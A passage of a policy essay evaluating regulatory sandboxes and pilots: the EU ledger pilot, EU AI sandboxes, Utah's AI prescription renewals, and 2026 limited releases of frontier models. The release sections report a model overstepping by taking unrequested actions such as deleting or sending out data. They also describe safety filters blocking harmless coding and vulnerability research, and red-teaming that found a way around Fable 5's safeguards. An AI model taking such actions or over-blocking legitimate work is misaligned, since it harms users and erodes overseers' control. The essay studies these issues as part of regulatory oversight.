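| ESMA's interim reports | Every year | Every two years |

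Smaller operators could choose a simplified version with a €10 billion cap. The Commission would decide by 2030 whether to move the pilot's rules into permanent law. Some member states worried that a long pilot would discourage investment, while others wanted to keep it experimental. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on October 9, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). EU leaders had called for a final agreement by the end of the year.

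Regulators learned something about how to design a pilot but very little about whether trading on ledgers is safe, so the case for a cap almost 17 times as high rests on the need for more activity. In the example above, a cap of €7 billion would be enough for the platform to earn back its costs. The real threshold is unknown and probably differs between companies, but a regulator could raise the cap in smaller steps and require a set amount of trading data before each one. The proposal instead increases the possible exposure and halves the number of reports.

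Hardly anyone depended on the pilot when ESMA recommended making it permanent, so this isn't lock-in in the usual sense, though dependence may come later. Ledger Insights reports that Nasdaq, Boerse Stuttgart and others have asked for no cap or, failing that, one of €1.5 trillion. From June 2027 the European Central Bank will accept securities issued on regulated ledger platforms as collateral for its lending (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB to accept DLT-issued securities as collateral from June 2027*). Banks that borrow against these securities would then have a reason to oppose closing the platforms.

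### What the EU's AI sandboxes will publish

Each EU country had to have an AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026, but an amendment to the AI Act moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. Some countries started early, including Spain, which admitted 12 high-risk systems to a sandbox in 2025 and used the experience to write compliance guides.

The Act also allows companies to test certain high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 limits these tests to six months. A company can extend a test once, for up to six more months, by notifying the authority in advance and explaining why it needs the time. If the authority doesn't answer the original application within 30 days, the company may go ahead, provided national law recognizes automatic approval. The Act sets no general cap on the number of participants, but the company's testing plan must define the population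 it will cover.

Six months could be enough for a well-prepared trial. In stage 2, the office agent needed 88 days to produce and submit a clean record, or 135 days if the record included two harmful sessions. A year is harder to justify for a product that changes every few months.

Under the EU AI Act, an exit report can become public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. The Commission and the board of national regulators also need the company's agreement to see it. A company can use a good exit report to speed up its later safety assessment and leave a bad one out of its application. A regulator in another country might then unknowingly repeat a failed test.

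Annual reports partly correct this. They must cover incidents, lessons and possible changes to the law, and national authorities must publish them, at least in summary. But the first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that launches one right at the 2027 deadline need not report until August 2028. Summaries are also useful only if they include numbers. Another regulator could not learn which safeguards failed from a line such as "Several participants improved their safeguards".

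### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah already has results from an AI pilot. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. On January 6, 2026, it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

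A patient renewing a prescription through Doctronic chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and each of the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system handles requests on its own and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. In the first phase, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on requests, refusals and the physicians' decisions, according to Healthesystems.

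Counting each group of medicines separately is sensible, since a good record with cholesterol drugs is weak evidence about drugs that need regular blood tests. But even if physicians found no dangerous errors in all 1,250 reviewed cases for one group, they could only rule out a rate above about 1 in 400. The state also needs to set an error rate above which the system can't advance. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists physician review, patient satisfaction and time to renewal among the required measurements. Satisfaction and time to renewal measure convenience, and a patient may be very satisfied with a renewal that a careful doctor would have refused.

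Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January through September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company says its system agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and caused no adverse events. But physicians flagged 13 of the renewals they reviewed for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, more than 2 percent of those renewals were flagged.

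Both sets of figures can be true, because a physician who checks a renewal before it goes out can prevent the harm. A clean record from that stage therefore reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's. The 97 percent figure should also be compared with how often two doctors agree on the same request, since they would sometimes disagree. The state should find out why the AI did not complete about three quarters of requests, because it would be a good sign if the AI sent difficult cases to a doctor but not if patients gave up halfway.

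The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by calling each agreement a controlled test and noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a reasonable argument against suspension at that stage, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consultation. Doctors who handle renewals every day could have helped decide what the pilot should measure.

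In October, Utah expanded its program. It now has health pilots with four companies (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). One pilot extends AI prescribing to first-time acne treatment, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

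The outside evaluators and the review of every acne case look like improvements. But the state expanded before it had finished checking the first pilot. In November, Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's figures, with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. The 12-month term ends in early January 2027, so the state will soon have to decide what to do with the pilot. Its decision would be much more convincing if it first published the disagreement rate for each group of medicines and the rate above which it would not let the system work alone.

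### Five checks on whether a scheme produced learning

A regulator can use the same five checks for any of these schemes.

One test of a trial scheme is whether the regulator wrote down its questions first. Utah, for example, could ask how often the system renews a prescription that two independent doctors would refuse. The plan should then state how many cases the regulator needs, what result would change its mind, and which rule it would change. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviewed renewals without such an error, so the 1,250 reviews for one group of medicines are too few to do so.

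**Did the scheme publish an exit report for every participant?** Each report should give the number of users, the incidents, and the exemptions the company used. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a successful test from one like 360X's, which used no exemptions.

**Did the scheme publish its failures?** The published record should include companies that withdrew and tests that ended early. If 20 companies enter and only the ten best results appear, the scheme will look safer than it was. Japan's drug agency avoids this problem by reporting on a product's data even after its maker withdraws.

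One test of whether a trial scheme has taught the regulator anything is whether a decision depended on the results. The regulator should be able to name a rule that it changed or kept because of the trial, and the evidence that led it to do so. Keeping a rule counts as learning if the trial showed that the rule is needed. Admitting more companies doesn't count by itself, because the regulator might have admitted them whatever the results.

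**What did each answer cost?** This can be estimated as

cost per answer = (regulator's costs + companies' costs + expected harm to users) ÷ questions answered

A question counts as answered only if the evidence is good enough to settle a decision. Suppose a sandbox admits 20 companies, each with one question. The regulator spends $1.5 million, the companies spend a total of $2 million on reports, and the expected harm is $500,000. If five questions are answered, the $4 million total comes to $800,000 per answer. If a laboratory could have answered the same questions for $200,000 each, the sandbox was a poor way to learn, although it may have helped the companies in other ways.

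Regulators can often reduce the number of cases each company needs by having several companies test the same question and pooling their results. If five companies each complete 600 cases without an error, each company's results can rule out an error rate of 1 in 200, and the combined 3,000 cases can rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000. Pooling works only if the systems are similar enough to combine and the companies define an error in the same way.

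| Check | EU ledger pilot | EU AI sandboxes | Utah renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first | The law told ESMA which subjects to review | Each plan must state objectives and methods | The agreement lists measurements |
| Public results | ESMA's 2025 review | Annual reports, but exit reports only by agreement | Journalists obtained and published the company's data |
| Failures | The review reports low activity and missing evidence | Annual reports must cover incidents | The data include 13 safety disagreements |
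| Effect on decisions | Commission proposed looser limits without good safety evidence | Too early to tell | State expanded before finishing its review |

None of the three has published enough to calculate a cost per answer. The ledger pilot does best on openness, since anyone can read ESMA's review and see how weak the evidence was. It does worse on decisions, because its reviewers recommended looser limits despite the weak evidence.

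### What companies gain and what users risk

Defenders of sandboxes argue that they produce clearer rules and more skilled regulators. The ledger pilot gives some support for this. ESMA's advice on CSD Prague's application led the company to run its ledger on two computers instead of one. 360X's difficulties revealed a specific rule that was hard to combine with ledger trading. In both cases, regulators learned from the applications before there was much trading to study. An AI regulator could learn a lot by working through a safety plan with a developer, even if few people ever used the product.

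A regulator may not need to waive any rules to learn about a novel AI system. It could give advice, run workshops or examine test versions. Relaxing a rule is worthwhile only if the regulator needs to see what happens without it.

The UK funding study gives some support to critics who worry that trial schemes favor certain companies. If admission brings more capital and the regulator rejects about two thirds of applicants, officials are influencing which companies get funded. Hellmann and colleagues' finding of wider benefits makes this less worrying, as long as other companies can use what the regulator learns, which they can't if the results stay private. The EU gives start-ups and other small businesses priority in its planned EU-level AI sandbox, which may help newcomers but doesn't make the results public.

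Weakened protection for users is a more serious concern. The EU's AI sandboxes suspend fines for companies that follow the rules of the test, but keep them liable for damage. In Utah, Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article described by Nonalgorithmic. The state also exempted the company from the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms may make those remedies hard to use.

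The waiver on medical records could also reduce what the state learns. If a patient has a bad reaction months later, investigators need to know what the AI asked, what the patient answered and what information the AI could see. A regulator should therefore almost never waive record-keeping rules during a trial, even if it waives the rule that a doctor must approve each renewal.

Companies might avoid a sandbox that published everything, because rivals could copy their methods. The regulator can protect trade secrets by leaving out technical details and delaying publication for a few months. It should still publish incidents, numbers of users and the reasons for its decision. A company that accepts relief from the law in exchange for evidence has little ground to object to its publication.

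## Restricted releases of frontier AI models judged against these steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI explained the last step in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Outside partners tested the larger versions before the public could use them. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

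The Cornell survey is a fair example of learning, since a large jump in credibility would have been a reason to wait. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence, because anyone who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own computer, which left OpenAI with no logs to search. The delay protected the public for less than nine months, because two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model in August.

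By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest models on their own servers, so they could limit access by customer and withdraw it later.

### How access narrowed and widened in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants in the program, Project Glasswing, were supposed to use it for defense. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* lists Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among them.

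In May, OpenAI offered three levels of access for security work, according to Claw Times. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders faced fewer restrictions on tasks such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Organizations that protect critical infrastructure could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, which would help them test their defenses with controlled attacks.

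The companies chose their own customers until June 2, when President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role. On May 21, he had put off signing a broader version, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). One draft included a 90-day review, according to *Trump Orders Voluntary 30-Day Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (Particle.news).

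The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the trusted-partner stage lasts.

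On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Glasswing participants. Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both versions, with roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

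OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the most capable of which was Sol, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. This was the government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26. The same day, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

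The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview began.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which organizations could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). At the start of August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

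The White House didn't publish the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents. The framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and doesn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. For the 30-day review, it calls for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model and limits on employees' access to it.

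In late September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, but the administration announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | GPT-5.6, June 26 | August framework |
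|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the limit | Nationality, in practice everyone | Approved companies | No known cap on use |
| Who set the limit | Commerce Department | White House offices, by request | Agencies, with comments from three developers |
| End date | None | None, though OpenAI expected "coming weeks" | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Evidence requested | Not specified in the directive, by Anthropic's account | Further tests, with no public pass mark | Classified tests of cyber ability |
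| Who judged it | Commerce Department, after tests by its AI center | Officials, after tests by the same center | Officials from several offices |
| Public reasons | National security, without details | Security concerns, without details | Framework unpublished |

None of the three restrictions was a sunset clause. The framework's 30-day period works like the waiting periods Amodei proposed, because a company may proceed once the period ends.

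### What a list of approved companies limits

A cap of "about 20 companies" is loose because it doesn't limit how many people at each company use the model. If each company gave 50 employees access, 1,000 people could use GPT-5.6, but if each gave 10,000 access, 200,000 could. Suppose again that one person in 100,000 is a capable misuser. The chance of admitting at least one is then 1 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second. Checking the companies does little to lower that chance unless someone also checks their employees.

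Unauthorized people can gain access to a model even when its release is limited to a short list of users. The AI Track reports that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems.

Nationality was a worse unit because Anthropic could not measure it. A restriction meant for foreign nationals therefore also cut off Americans, including people using Mythos 5 to defend computer networks. Before choosing a unit, a regulator should ask the developer whether its systems can measure that unit.

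The GPT-5.6 list was also too short to provide much evidence about rare faults. Under the correction for similar sessions used for the office agent, the evidence can never be worth more than

largest effective sample = number of customers ÷ ρ

where ρ is the correlation between sessions at the same company. If ρ is 0.01, 20 companies can never provide evidence worth more than 2,000 independent sessions. Even a perfect record would only rule out faults that occur more than about once in 670 sessions.

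OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives a sensible reason for the preview: the company wanted to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Twenty companies could reveal common problems of that kind, but not how the safeguards would hold up against attackers, because the government had approved each customer partly to keep attackers out.

### Whether evidence widened access

The clearest case is the move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards. The US government, AISI and private testers then spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic then released the safeguarded version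 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for selected organizations. The tests addressed the main risk directly, and finding a universal jailbreak would have been a strong reason to delay. But Anthropic made the decision itself, and METR's later doubts about the company's monitoring are a reason to have an independent body judge the results.

The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 are harder to assess. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. This looks like learning, because the government restored access after the company fixed a specific problem and outsiders checked the fix.

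Anthropic, however, says the problem was minor from the start. The Amazon report demonstrated how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, most of them less capable, and all of them could do it. Anthropic also says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If this account is right, it is hard to see why the model had to be offline for more than two weeks. The government may have had evidence it could not share. But on June 12 Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the response was proportionate.

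The new filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. A regulator that counts only blocked attacks will always favor a stricter filter, so regulators should also measure how much legitimate work each filter stops.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the government was relying on the cap, because a model limited to a hundred vetted organizations needs fewer safeguards than one open to everyone.

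Wide release of GPT-5.6 was already planned, and Axios reports that the government supported it unless the additional tests raised concerns. CAISI then ran tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions. A bad result could presumably have delayed the release, but no pass mark was published, so outsiders can't tell how bad it would have had to be.

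The 20 customers may have had little effect on the length of the preview. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI planned to have people attack the safeguards for two more weeks before wide release, which came after 13 days. The testers could have done the same work if no customer had access, so the preview's main benefit was probably early access for those 20 companies.

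### Whether defenders used the head start

A head start protects people only if defenders fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. The June order called for a clearinghouse within 30 days to check reported flaws and coordinate patches. CNBC reported that it launched in mid-July, about two weeks late. By then, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public. Participants could still report flaws directly to software makers, but they did so without the clearinghouse that was supposed to set priorities.

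Thirteen days is also very short for this purpose. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Glasswing participants had about two months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

The head start did not entirely end with public release, since both companies kept their most sensitive cyber abilities for trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) mentions programs for such access. Anthropic plans something similar for biology: Fable 5 passes some requests about virology and toxicology to another model, and Anthropic wants to give professional researchers separate access to those abilities. Limits on tasks like these can last much longer than a limit on the whole model, because most customers hardly notice them.

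Lists of participants and counts of discovered flaws don't show whether anyone is safer. A better measure is

share of flaws closed = flaws with a patch installed ÷ flaws found

Suppose the participants find 1,000 serious flaws. Software makers confirm 600 and release patches for 300, and on average half of the affected users install each patch. The share closed is then 15 percent of the flaws found, although announcing 1,000 flaws would sound like a success. A regulator would need all four numbers to judge whether a head start had worked.

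Security researchers have good reason to object to this arrangement. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software find and fix many flaws, but a list of large companies excludes most of them. The public versions don't fully replace the restricted ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters block ambiguous requests, including requests to find vulnerabilities, even though defenders need to look for vulnerabilities every day. But a criminal could pose as a volunteer and use the same tool to find flaws. A practical answer is to verify individuals as well as companies and reserve places for people who maintain widely used software.

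### The dispute over whether this is licensing

The White House denies that it approves releases. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies make their own decisions. The June order supports this, and OpenAI described the preview as a response to a request.

Others involved described the government's role as approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Paubox reports. OpenAI could probably have legally refused, as the White House says, but refusing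 would have been very risky because the government had just forced a rival's models offline at 90 minutes' notice.

OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but its tests offer some support for it. Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If defenders gain more than attackers from a model, each week of restriction leaves more flaws unfixed. OpenAI also admits that its tests can't capture every way people might combine the model with other tools, so the actual balance between defenders and attackers could be different.

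*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries more about what a president could do with secret rules, such as letting one political party use a new model before an election while denying it to the other. No known evidence shows that this happened, but favoritism would be hard to detect if both the entry criteria and the list of partners were secret.

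Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, also describes the result as informal licensing without consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Smaller companies have a more practical complaint, as much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are, Fortune (2026) reports. Large developers that have read the framework can plan their releases around it, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

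The government has a reasonable case for keeping its cyber tests secret. A developer could train a model to do well on published tests, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. This doesn't justify hiding deadlines, entry criteria or how a company can challenge a decision, because publishing those wouldn't help anyone attack a computer.

Supporters of binding review want Congress to replace requests with law. Anthropic objected to the June 12 directive but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. These conditions would have helped in June, because a court could have asked to see the evidence against Fable.

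A law could also be too slow if it sets a fixed procedure and a dangerous flaw appears overnight. An emergency power that expires within days unless a court extends it would deal with this. The law's definitions may not fit next year's models, but regular review would help. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so for now the alternative to a voluntary process may be no process.

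### The GPT-5.6 preview as a full limited approval

The June preview used the same 20 companies to test the model and to give defenders a head start. The two tasks are easier to design separately, because a test needs many ordinary customers while a head start needs a few skilled ones. The redraft below covers only Sol and names CAISI as the regulator because it already tests frontier models. Congress would have to give CAISI the power to enforce these terms, although OpenAI could accept them voluntarily.

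> 1. **Scope.** This approval covers the version of Sol that CAISI tested. OpenAI must request a new approval before it adds tools, weakens safeguards or raises the model's score on the agreed cyber tests by more than 5 percent.
> 2. **General customers.** OpenAI may admit 20,000 customers, each with up to 100 sessions. It verifies their identity and chooses them by lottery from at least 40,000 applicants. All safeguards stay on.
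> 3. **Defenders.** OpenAI may give a less restricted version to 100 organizations, including maintainers of free software, with up to 20 named users each. CAISI publishes the entry criteria and explains each refusal within five working days.
> 4. **Term.** The approval ends after 75 days.
> 5. **Evidence.** By day 55, OpenAI reports how often Sol took serious actions that users had not requested, compared with GPT-5.5. It also reports the flaws that defenders found, confirmed and patched. CAISI pays outside experts to attack the safeguards and receives their results directly.
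> 6. **Renewal test.** OpenAI may release the general version to everyone if the data rule out a doubling of serious unrequested actions and the experts know of no unfixed jailbreak that gives attackers broad new abilities. The defenders' version stays capped until software makers have patched 80 percent of the critical flaws confirmed in the first 30 days.
> 7. **Suspension.** If someone finds such a jailbreak, OpenAI switches off the affected abilities within 24 hours. CAISI may suspend the whole model only if that is not enough, and must give OpenAI its reasons in writing.
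> 8. **Late decisions.** If OpenAI does not report by day 55, the approval ends on day 75. If CAISI does not decide by day 75, the approval continues under the same caps until it does.
> 9. **Publication.** CAISI publishes its decision, the main results and its reasons within 14 days, without details that would help an attacker.

Condition 5 concerns unrequested actions because OpenAI's system card had already reported that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, though this was still rare. Serious cases would include deleting data or sending it outside the company. Ordinary customers' use can show how often this happens, and the applicants who lose the lottery are a fair comparison group because they still have GPT-5.5. The people who review the logs should not know which model produced each session.

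Suppose GPT-5.5 takes a serious unrequested action once in 10,000 sessions. If 20,000 people in each group complete 100 sessions, and Sol is no worse, each group will have about 200 such actions. Sessions by the same customer are correlated, so with ρ at 0.01 these are worth about 100 independent cases. That is enough for a useful test:

| Sol's true rate compared with GPT-5.5 | Chance that Sol passes this part of the test |
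|---|---|
| The same | More than 99% |
| 30% higher | About 95% |
| Twice as high | About 5% |

The 20 companies in the real preview could not have provided enough data for this comparison, because their evidence was equivalent to at most 2,000 sessions. GPT-5.5 would be expected to take 0.2 such actions in that many sessions.

Admitting 20,000 people raises the risk of misuse. If one in 100,000 is a capable misuser, the chance that at least one gets in is about 18 percent. Checks that exclude 99 percent of misusers would cut that chance to 0.2 percent, and the safeguards would still limit what any misuser who still got in could do.

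The rule about jailbreaks uses a scale that Anthropic proposed after the Fable withdrawal. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable weakness would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same. Under condition 7, OpenAI would fix such a weakness while the model stayed available. A government tester should do the scoring, because a developer has an incentive to rate its own weaknesses as minor.

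The 75 days include a week to build up use, 30 days to complete the sessions, two weeks for late reports, four days to finish the file and 20 days for CAISI's decision. CAISI could decide as late as the last day, so the public might not have received Sol until September 9, two months later than it did.

Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how worried the regulator is before the trial. In the earlier example, a regulator that was 90 percent sure a system was benign was right to wait, but one that was 99 percent sure should have approved it at once if waiting would destroy more than about 17 percent of the system's value. A two-month delay takes up a third of the useful life of a model that customers will replace after six months. If CAISI's tests had already made it 99 percent sure about the general version, CAISI should have allowed the public release in July and used the rest of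 the approval to keep the defenders' version capped.
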